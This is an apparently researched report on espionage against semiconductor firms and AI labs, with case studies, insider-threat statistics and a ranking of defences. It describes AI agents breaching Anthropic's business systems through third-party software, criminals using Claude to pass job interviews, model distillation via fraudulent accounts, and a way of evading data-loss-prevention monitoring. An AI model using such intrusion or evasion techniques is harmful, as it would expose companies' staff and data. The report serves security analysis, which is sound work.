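A Dutch case involved copied files but no hired engineer. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip technology to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions. He had copied files from his employers and sent some over the messaging app Signal. There is little public evidence of what Russia did with them. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and is the only company that sells the type needed for the most advanced chips. A manual could help a factory that already has the right machines, but Russia has no company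 that can build machines like ASML's newest ones.

At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, the stolen information went to a supplier. Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had worked on reducing faulty chips, left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC. *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that from mid-2023 he met former colleagues in restaurants and private homes and had them log in to TSMC's database remotely so that the screens could be photographed with a phone. He collected more than ten documents containing important trade secrets, some about TSMC's most advanced process, 2-nanometre. He also asked another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, for information on manufacturing methods, gases, chemicals and equipment.

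Taiwanese prosecutors said Chen Li-ming wanted to help Tokyo Electron's etching machines qualify for 2-nanometre production. To do that, an equipment maker needs to know what its customer requires and where its own machines fall short, but it doesn't need to copy the whole process. TSMC said it discovered the leak through routine monitoring. There were no copied files to trace because the material was photographed, but the logins were recorded.

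On 30 July 2026, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two of the defendants, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Chen Li-ming received ten years and Chen Wei-chieh six, under the national security law and other laws (CNA, *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞*, 2026). Two former colleagues who had helped Chen Li-ming received three and two years and did not appeal.

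TSMC continued to do business with Tokyo Electron after the case. In June 2026 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, told shareholders that Tokyo Electron was still an excellent supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). TSMC had good reason to say so, because few companies can make such equipment and changing suppliers could disrupt its factories. A company can dismiss an untrustworthy employee much more easily than replace a supplier it depends on.

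Another TSMC case has not yet reached a verdict. On 20 July 2026, prosecutors charged a former deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents for use in China (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). Prosecutors say the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military.

The most ambitious attempt to use former employees' knowledge may be a Chinese effort to build an advanced lithography machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that uses extreme ultraviolet light, which can print the finest circuit patterns. The project reportedly offered large signing bonuses and gave some recruits false names to use at work. The team also used parts from older ASML machines, and recent graduates took components apart to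 learn how to copy them. The machine could generate the light but had not produced a working chip. According to Reuters, the government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype is therefore evidence of fast progress on one part of the problem. ASML built its own first prototype in 2001, but chips made with this technology did not go on sale until 2019. One of the Chinese team's main difficulties was obtaining precise enough optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. During the Cold War, Zeiss had a Western company in Oberkochen and an Eastern one in Jena, and the Eastern one relied on the Stasi.

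### What documents, samples and people provided

The Toshiba and Siemens designs are the clearest example of the limits of stolen documents. They were presumably accurate, but the East Germans could not use them because their factories worked differently. Documents were more useful to UMC, which already ran modern chip factories and had hired engineers who knew the files. This fits the finding that stolen information helped industries close to the frontier most. Even a document that doesn't describe a whole product can be valuable, because a few settings may be enough for a company that has solved most of a problem and is stuck on the rest.

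A sample is harder to fake than a document and gives engineers something to measure their own work against. They can take a chip apart layer by layer and photograph the circuit. But they cannot tell from the chip which temperatures, gases and order of steps produced it, so even a perfect copy of the layout may not work. Computers were easier to copy because East German engineers could build a similar machine from parts they already had or could buy. A lithography machine is much harder to copy because some of its components are as hard to make as the machine is to design.

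Experienced people bring tacit knowledge, including what their old employer tried without success. They can tell which instructions matter and adapt a process to different equipment. The East Germans had to do this without help from the original designers. Khan, too, could judge what his suppliers sent him.

CXMT mass-produced memory chips, while East Germany made only small quantities of its one-megabit chip. Hiring engineers may not explain this difference, because CXMT also had generous state support, bought foreign equipment and licensed patents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. It is also unclear from the recent cases how much engineers contribute without stolen files, because most of them were accused of bringing files with them. The Shenzhen prototype suggests that people and old parts can achieve a lot but cannot quickly replace an industry of specialised suppliers.

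Hiring a competitor's engineers and using their general skills is usually legal, but taking files or passing on a specific secret from memory is not. Contracts can add restrictions, such as barring an employee from joining a competitor for a set time, and so can governments. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make certain advanced chips, even if they take nothing from their employers. Jinhua's acquittal shows that evidence against the engineers or the company that hired them may not be enough to convict the company that was supposed to benefit.

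The hardest cases involve no documents. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, arguing that he could help Samsung just by warning its engineers when they were about to try something that would not work. Such a warning might save months of experiments and would leave no file for investigators to find. In August 2015, when Liang had been at Samsung for four years, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working there until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

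## Theft and surveillance at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, planned to combine stolen files with his own experience, much as engineers who left Micron and Samsung had done. He copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI computing systems and founded a company in China that proposed to build a similar system. A jury heard the evidence against him in January 2026, so his case is much better documented than other recent incidents at AI companies.

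### What Ding took, and when Google noticed

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. Training such a model can occupy thousands of chips at once, and coordinating them badly wastes a lot of expensive computing time. Ding's files described Google's own chips and the software that coordinates them. Part of that software, the cluster management system, prioritises tasks and assigns them to the chips, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Google intended some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

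The files did not contain a finished model that a competitor could run. A competitor would have needed a factory able to make the chips in order to use the chip designs. The software documents were probably more useful to a start-up, because chips bought from another company pose many of the same coordination problems.

Ding began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese company offered him the job of chief technology officer. He then spent nearly five months in China, where he helped the company raise money. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still working for Google. He presented it to investors in Beijing that November. A Zhisuan document mentioned his experience with Google's platform and added,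 "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

According to the original US Department of Justice indictment, Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and logs of employees' file transfers. It also had a data loss prevention system that monitored certain data transfers. Ding got around this system by copying text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. The new files presumably lacked whatever the system used to recognise the originals.

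Google became alarmed only when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. That was about a year and a half after his first upload. According to the indictment, he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted them. At the end of December, Google learned of his presentation in Beijing, searched his past network activity, and found the earlier uploads. By then Ding had resigned. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him seem to be at work while he was in China.

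Google's logs had recorded the theft long before anyone at the company looked for it. Similarly, the monitoring system at Los Alamos flagged Wen Ho Lee's file transfers in 1993, but nobody followed up.

### Theft, but not espionage

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The number of files he was accused of taking had risen from 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government.

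Their evidence came mostly from his attempts to raise money and win support. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that his presentations to investors stressed China's national AI policies. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. A company memo from December 2023 listed government agencies and universities as possible customers.

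The jury took only three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that Judge Vince Chhabria had let the espionage charges go ahead in June 2025, but said the claim that Ding wanted to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious". On 20 August 2026, Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and upheld the other seven. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

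The judge's doubts seem reasonable. A founder looking for money in China has a commercial reason to praise government priorities, whether or not he cares about them. Ding's application to the Shanghai program is stronger evidence, because he asked a government for support and offered something in return. But he could also have applied just to get rich.

In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. Each remaining count carried a maximum of ten years. Taiwan's courts had given the former TSMC engineer Chen Li-ming ten years for taking far fewer documents. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

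On 19 October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities. One was MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, and the other three were linked to MiraclePlus. The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) sets out the penalties for the MiraclePlus funds, which include freezing their property under US jurisdiction and banning nearly all transactions with them. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

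The law behind the sanctions covers foreign companies that knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft. The government did not have to prove to a jury that anyone meant to help the Chinese state. The US government had also hurt the chipmaker Jinhua with export controls years before a court acquitted it. Losing access to American finance may seriously harm an incubator that invests in many start-ups. The sanctions also give other investors a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

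### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him.

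Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. A court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device, trace its origin and identify the employee who planted it, but its statement, quoted in Tucker (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, does not explain how the models did this. The criminal complaint cites more ordinary evidence. It says the conference room had no camera, but other office cameras filmed Alfozan nearby almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. It also says he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

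After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag in another room, and OpenAI staff found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder inside. If OpenAI had announced its discovery immediately, it would probably not have got the footage. GE had also gained by keeping quiet while the FBI pursued Xu Yanjun.

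A hidden recorder cannot capture model weights, but it can capture algorithmic insights. According to the complaint, people in that room often discussed unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments. Software that detects file copying would not detect eavesdropping. OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover conversations. It is not publicly known what the recorder picked up.

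Alfozan is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage. Prosecutors can prove the charge without showing whom the recordings were for, and the complaint does not explain this. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the case as an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal from OpenAI and spoke of a threat to national security, but Alfozan's nationality does not show that he worked for Saudi Arabia. If he did plant the device, he could also have wanted the recordings for a competitor or for himself.

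### A way in through business software

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. They said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. The company said this exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

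A security start-up benefits from a dramatic demonstration and Anthropic has customers to reassure, so neither is neutral, but both accept that outsiders got in. Anthropic could guard its weights very well and still depend on other companies' software for ordinary office work.

Salary records and internal messages could help a foreign intelligence service even if they contained no technical secrets, because they might show who works on what, who feels underpaid and who has fallen out with a manager. When the FBI wanted the GE engineer to seem worth recruiting, it had him complain about his boss. An intelligence officer who could read a company's messages might find a real complaint like that.

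Cathedral's account also suggests that such an entry could take little effort. RAND's second-lowest class of attack, OC2, covers what one capable professional could do in several weeks. Cathedral's agents needed less than a day, although this may not include the time its staff spent preparing them.

### Job applicants with false identities

Some intruders get legitimate access by getting hired under someone else's name. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state. A worker applies with a stolen identity and, once hired, asks the employer to send a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American connection.

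Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops at her home in Arizona. Her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In June 2025, prosecutors described another scheme in which someone abroad opened export-controlled files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. These workers may take the jobs for the wages, but they can still steal any files their employer gives them access to.

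KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff to recognise online deception, hired a North Korean IT worker for its internal AI team in July 2024. It had held four video interviews and run a background check, which found nothing wrong because the worker had used a real American's identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop began loading malware, and it cut off the machine the same evening.

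AI has made this kind of infiltration easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work. Some could not write basic code or professional English without it. A senior research post would still be hard to get this way, because leading AI researchers tend to know one another. Contractor and support engineering jobs would probably be easier to get, because the people in them are less well known. Meeting new employees in person and handing them their laptops would stop the simplest version of the scheme.

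### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, needs no break-in because the lab sends out the useful material itself. For each answer a competitor collects, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the original model's answer, p₁ is the probability the copying model assigned to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. The loss falls as the copying model becomes more likely to write the original answer. The competitor does not need the original model's weights.

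Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University generated 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used the examples to turn a small model from Meta into a chatbot called Alpaca. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found that models trained this way copied the original's style much better than its knowledge.

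Copying works better when the answers include the reasoning steps. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics. OpenAI had already decided in 2024 to hide its reasoning models' full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. An ordinary busy customer might also reach the average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours limits on chip exports to China, which gave it a reason to stress the harm. But US security agencies made similar accusations against six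 Chinese firms that September.

The law used against Ding also does not fit distillation well. Ding took documents that Google kept secret, whereas a distiller collects answers that a lab sold to it. Using false accounts breaks the lab's terms, but the answers are hardly secret. A lab can check customers' identities and block suspicious accounts, but it has to keep sending out answers to stay in business.

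### What the labs tell their staff

Frontier labs now train employees to expect spies. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the labs have staff use privacy screens on public transport and wipe whiteboards before cleaners arrive. Staff also learn to be wary of romantic approaches and of wearing clothes with the company's name. OpenAI's briefings include a story about Russian intelligence sending women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms and then trying both men and women. Anthropic requires more than one employee to approve access to its core datasets.

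It is unclear how much of this is a response to the recorder. The article appeared three days after the charge against Alfozan became public, so many of the measures are probably older. It also gets his name and age wrong, so its other details may also be wrong. The best-documented change since the discovery is the camera that OpenAI put in the conference room. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, in a separate dispute over sensitive information.

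Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to search records of employees' activity for suspicious behaviour, according to The Korea Daily. If that is right, Facade was running throughout the year in which Ding uploaded his files, but it did not prevent the theft. It is not publicly known whether it flagged him.

Gekker and colleagues recommend developing personnel vetting for jobs with access to sensitive AI capabilities, although it is not among the ten priorities their consulted experts rated most important. Vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. Training would not have stopped him either, because he already knew he was breaking the rules. But training might have helped the colleague who scanned Ding's badge as a favour, perhaps without knowing what it was for.

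## How the spies got in and which defences worked

Google took about a year and a half to notice that Linwei Ding was copying its files, quicker than most of the discoveries in the table below. Time undetected runs from the first known theft until an employer or government identified the thief or acted on a suspicion.

| Case | Route in | Motive | Time undetected | What ended it | What the thief's side gained |
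|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, Los Alamos | Insider sent by an ally | Communist conviction | About 5 years in the US | Decoded Soviet telegrams | Plutonium bomb design, perhaps saving a year or two |
| Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | Insider who volunteered | Politics | About 5 years | Decoded telegrams identified him, but nobody charged him | A second account to check the design against |
| David Greenglass, Los Alamos | Insider recruited through family | Politics, family and money | About 5 years | A courier's confession | Sketches he could not fully explain |
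| A. Q. Khan, FDO | Insider at a subcontractor | Probably patriotism | Up to 3 years | A transfer to other work, after which he left | Centrifuge designs and supplier contacts |
| KGB's Line X | Agents, purchases and visiting delegations | Orders from Soviet industry | About 11 years | A French agent inside the KGB | Thousands of documents and machines |
| Adolf Tolkachev, Moscow | Insider who volunteered | Hatred of the Soviet system, money, recognition | About 6 years | Betrayal, probably by a fired CIA officer | Early knowledge of Soviet radars and missiles |
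| East German chip espionage | Agents, many inside Western companies | Not recorded in the surviving catalogue | Up to 21 years | The collapse of East Germany | Higher productivity, but no competitive memory chip |
| W-88 warhead data | Unknown | Unknown | Source never identified | Unknown | Some secret data, perhaps the whole design |
| Jet engine suppliers (alleged) | Hacking of parts makers, and two insiders at Safran | State orders | About 4 years until the first known warning | Unclear | Unknown |
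| Xu Yanjun and GE | Invitation to lecture, leading to an insider | The engineer felt honoured | 5 months | An FBI lead and GE's cooperation | Possibly five restricted training files |
| TSMC | Former employee at a supplier, helped by insiders | Helping his new employer | Up to 2 years | TSMC's monitoring | Details of its most advanced process |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Insider | His own start-up | About 1.5 years | A later upload, then a search of old logs | Documents on AI computing, of unknown benefit |
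| OpenAI recorder | Insider (accused, and denies it) | Unknown | About 2 days | Staff found the device | Unknown |

Nearly every row of the table involves an insider, but their motives varied widely. Fuchs wanted to help the Soviet Union, Tolkachev wanted to damage it, and Ding wanted his own company. Governments exposed most of the older spies by reading a rival's messages or recruiting its officers, whereas several of the recent thefts from companies ended because the employer noticed something. Larger collections of cases can help check whether these are typical, as long as the collections' own biases are clear.

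### Three larger collections

Herbig's 209 cases of espionage by Americans come from press accounts, biographies and other published histories. Herbig includes people who defected, died or made a deal before a court could convict them, if the evidence against them was clear. The table groups the cases by when the espionage began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
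| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement was the only or main motive | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. These percentages are rough because coders judged the motives from published sources, not interviews. Friends or relatives recruited about a third of the spies who did not volunteer.

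The share of volunteers is probably too high, because the FBI's stings and its watch on embassies catch them more easily than trained recruits.

The fall in long spying careers that Herbig calls "heartening" is partly an artifact of the data, which end in 2015, before some long-serving spies would have been caught. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for about 30 years with his wife's help before the FBI arrested them in 2009. Someone who began in 1995 and lasted as long would not have been caught until 2025.

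The figures on detection are weaker still. Published sources mention 258 methods of detection for the 209 people, of which 32 percent are surveillance and 28 percent are tips. Surveillance often confirms a suspicion that began some other way, so it is hard to tell what first drew attention to a spy. Herbig also warns that the authorities may withhold or even doctor these details to protect their methods. Only 48 of the 209 worked in scientific or professional jobs, so most of the cases are only loosely comparable to spying in a research laboratory.

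The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, lists 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where CSIS could identify the culprits and their aims, 49 percent of the incidents directly involved Chinese soldiers or officials, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent involved other people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials. Hacking was used in 46 percent, and 54 percent targeted commercial technology. CSIS gives no figures on the spies' motives, how many volunteered, or how cases were detected, though it says Chinese recruiters usually rely on sex or money.

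The CSIS list excludes smuggling and more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, so it misses many ordinary commercial thefts. An entry may cover one engineer or a campaign against 72 organisations. Some attacks appear twice, such as hackers' attempts on 23 gas pipeline companies, which are listed under both June 2012 and February 2013. CSIS calls the list incomplete and says the increase after 2009 may partly reflect Washington's greater willingness to name China. It also claims that nationality predicts espionage while ethnicity does not. That may be true, but the list cannot establish it because it includes only Chinese cases and doesn't compare spies with people who never spied.

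In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) deliberately collected only failures. They wrote for managers of nuclear facilities and drew on mistakes by intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and politicians' bodyguards. They found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

Their guide has no figures on volunteering, but it cites a study of employees who sabotaged computer systems. In 92 percent of those cases the sabotage followed a dismissal, a dispute or another setback at work, and 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Plenty of loyal employees also have disputes at work and worry their colleagues, and a study of saboteurs does not measure how many. A manager who acted on every such warning might therefore repeat the mistakes of mass screening.

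### Ranking the routes

CSIS calls hacking China's preferred method of spying, while Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, ranks insiders as the most damaging route. Both can be right, because hackers can easily attack many targets, while an insider knows which files matter and can explain them. For research theft, the evidence supports ranking insiders first, hacking second, suppliers third and academic exchanges last. The order of the first two is the least certain because so much hacking stays secret.

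The closest match to a company's problem comes from *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), which covers 29 cases in which insiders used computers to steal from American organisations for foreign ones. The paper draws the cases from a Carnegie Mellon University database and excludes thefts of classified or export-controlled information. Full-time employees were responsible in 25 cases and a contractor in only one. In 22 cases the insider meant to benefit an organisation or government in their country of birth, but the paper includes only cases with a foreign beneficiary, so this doesn't show how many foreign-born employees steal.

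In 17 of the 21 cases where the level of access is known, the insider had an authorised account. The others bribed colleagues, stole passwords or tricked people into helping. None of these insiders is known to have used malicious software or exploited a technical flaw.

Spies who came through a supplier usually did not need to recruit anyone at the target. Khan found what he needed at a Urenco subcontractor. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a company that transcribed secret congressional testimony, took home papers he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Union. He had worked there for two months and had no security clearance. In 2011, according to CSIS, Chinese hackers broke into RSA, which makes devices for logging in securely, and used what they stole to attack others. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes two engineers from a parts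 supplier who photographed machinery in a Goodyear tyre factory with a phone after Goodyear left them unescorted. The TSMC case is the exception among the documented supplier cases, because the former employee still needed people inside TSMC.

Academic exchanges more often led to an insider, as Xu's invitations did at GE and Honeywell. Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer who went to lecture in his country of birth, where a company offered him consulting work. It paid him more than $150,000 over more than five years for his employer's trade secrets. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US military's Pacific headquarters, met a Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011, began an affair with her and gave her classified information. Prosecutors never charged her, so it is unclear whether she was working for Chinese intelligence.

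Soviet visitors and conference delegates sometimes brought home useful research from exchanges without recruiting anyone. John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, let graduate students from China and Iran work on export-controlled drone technology despite warnings that this was illegal. Exchanges supplied a small part of what Moscow obtained, so they rank last as a way to take secrets. They are still a good way to meet people with access to secrets.

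### Ranking the defences

The defences below are in rough order of how well the evidence supports them.

| Defence | Did it prevent theft? | Did it reveal theft? | Can a private company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and logs on documents and data | Partly | Yes, when someone checked the logs | Yes |
| Sources and codebreaking inside the rival service | Sometimes, through warnings and expulsions | Yes, often years later | No, but a government may warn it |
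| Cooperation with police | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Compartmentalization | Partly | No | Yes |
| Colleagues' reports | Sometimes | Yes, when managers acted | Yes |
| Deception | Sometimes | Yes, once there was a suspect | Yes, preferably with police |
| Vetting | Little evidence | Occasionally, when repeated | Partly |
| Prosecution | Unknown | Sometimes, through confessions | No, though it can sue |

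The best measure of how well limits prevent theft comes from Tolkachev's institute. He delivered far less film under its tighter rules, though fear and the CIA's caution also contributed. Logs did less to prevent theft because Google and Los Alamos did not follow up on theirs in time.

It makes sense to check departing employees' logs first, because most of the insiders Collins and colleagues studied stole shortly before resigning or taking another job. Two of them were caught at the airport with one-way tickets. But an insider may know how the monitoring works. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working at the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him.

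Requiring two people to approve access makes theft harder for someone acting alone, but thieves sometimes work together. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10 percent of insider crimes were conspiracies. In a Swedish study of people convicted of spying in Europe between 2008 and 2024, a third had worked with others, such as partners or colleagues, according to Nordic Defence Sector.

**Sources inside the rival service.** Codebreakers and agents inside foreign services exposed Fuchs, Hall and Line X, and an American source gave Tolkachev away to the Soviets. These sources exposed spies even when the target's own security had noticed nothing, but usually only after years of spying. A company can't run agents inside a foreign intelligence service, but it may learn of a theft from an outsider by luck. The manufacturer whose engineer had gone abroad to lecture discovered the theft when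 it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the foreign company.

GE's help in catching Xu is the best example of a company cooperating with police. Companies that cooperate attract publicity and lose some control over the investigation. The police also have to be interested, and they are more likely to pursue a suspected foreign intelligence officer than an employee who took files to a competitor.

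At Los Alamos, compartmentalization restricted Greenglass far more than Fuchs or Hall. Many companies could compartmentalize better. In 18 of the 23 cases where Collins and colleagues could tell where the material came from, the insider had taken material from outside their own job as well as from within it.

Dividing information can also make threats harder to detect. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the US Army base at Fort Hood in 2009, investigators had found his emails to a suspected terrorist. Neither of two FBI-led offices was monitoring his later messages, because each thought the other was doing it.

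**Colleagues' reports.** The photographs from Goodyear's factory came to light because an IT manager at the supplier found them in an engineer's email and told Goodyear. Colleagues notice things that software does not, but they need a reason to report them. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemen later arrested over alleged links to al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about holy war. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did.

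Managers have their own reasons not to report worrying employees. Hasan's superiors gave him good reviews despite his poor work and violent views, partly because removing him would have taken a lot of effort and he was about to move to another base. Bunn and Sagan recommend rewarding good security and scrapping pointless rules, because pointless rules teach employees to ignore the useful ones.

**Deception.** False documents helped to catch Judith Coplon and Xu. In 2012 Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, left secrets in a hollow tree for FBI agents he thought were Russian officers. Such a trap can stop a spy before any real harm is done, but it requires a suspect first. Some of the people it catches might never have found a real buyer. A company that tried it alone could spoil a police investigation or alert the thief.

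**Vetting.** Many insiders became a risk only after they were hired. Leonid Smirnov had worked for years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Repeated checks have a somewhat better record than checks at hiring. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, had been selling secrets to Russia for more than a year when he failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result prompted an investigation, and he was arrested in November 1996.

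A worrying background check need not lead to dismissal. In 1943 the army investigator Boris Pash reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer might still be connected to the Communist Party. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Pash preferred to keep him at Los Alamos but warn him and give him two bodyguards who would also watch him. A company can ask about outside jobs and conflicts of interest, but it lacks the government files that make deeper checks possible.

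**Prosecution.** *Prosecutions Under the EEA*, a chapter in a law book, reports that the US government had brought about 200 cases of ordinary trade secret theft but only about 18 of economic espionage. Proving that a thief meant to help another country is much harder than proving the theft itself, as Ding's case showed.

Convicted spies can expose others. Ana Montes, a US military intelligence analyst, pleaded guilty in 2002 to spying for Cuba and told the FBI about Marta Velazquez, who had recruited her in the 1980s. Velazquez moved to Sweden, where she could not be extradited. Whether prison deters other people is unknown, because a list of spies includes only those it did not deter.

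### The thefts that never happened

Any kind of prevention is hard to judge because a theft that never happened leaves no case to study. This could make vetting and deterrence look much less effective than they are, and favour detection, which produces arrests and court records. Vetting ranks low here because there is little evidence that it works, not because it has been shown to fail.

Some prevented espionage does appear in the records. The authorities caught 54 of the 209 people Herbig studied before they had passed anything on. But many of the 54 were amateurs who walked into FBI traps, so these cases are better evidence about stopping careless volunteers than about stopping trained agents.

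Thieves' records are better evidence. Xu had no reason to flatter foreign companies when he told Chinese engineers that tight security made bulk theft difficult. The Soviet lists of wanted technology could be even more useful. If historians could compare the orders that collectors filled with those they did not, they could look for defences shared by the targets of the unfilled orders, although some orders will have failed for other reasons.

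Counterintelligence services also keep records of failed approaches. *Spy Hunters in a High-Trust Society* (Ingesson, 2024) finds that Sweden detected some Soviet-bloc recruitment attempts early in the 1980s with willing help from the public, and attributes this help to high trust in the Security Service. A company could collect similar evidence by counting the suspicious approaches its staff report, but a rising count might mean more spies or more trust.

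CSIS found that reported Chinese espionage fell sharply after the United States and China agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial spying by their governments, then recovered within a year. Diplomacy may have worked briefly, or attacks may have been better hidden or reported late.

Companies can hire people to attack their defences before real spies do. Researchers tested 120 types of seal meant to show whether someone had opened a container. They defeated all of them, in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections did not detect the tampering. But a test is only useful if the defenders cannot prepare for it. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, managers of the guard company told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The company earned "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses.

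## What the cases imply for protecting model weights

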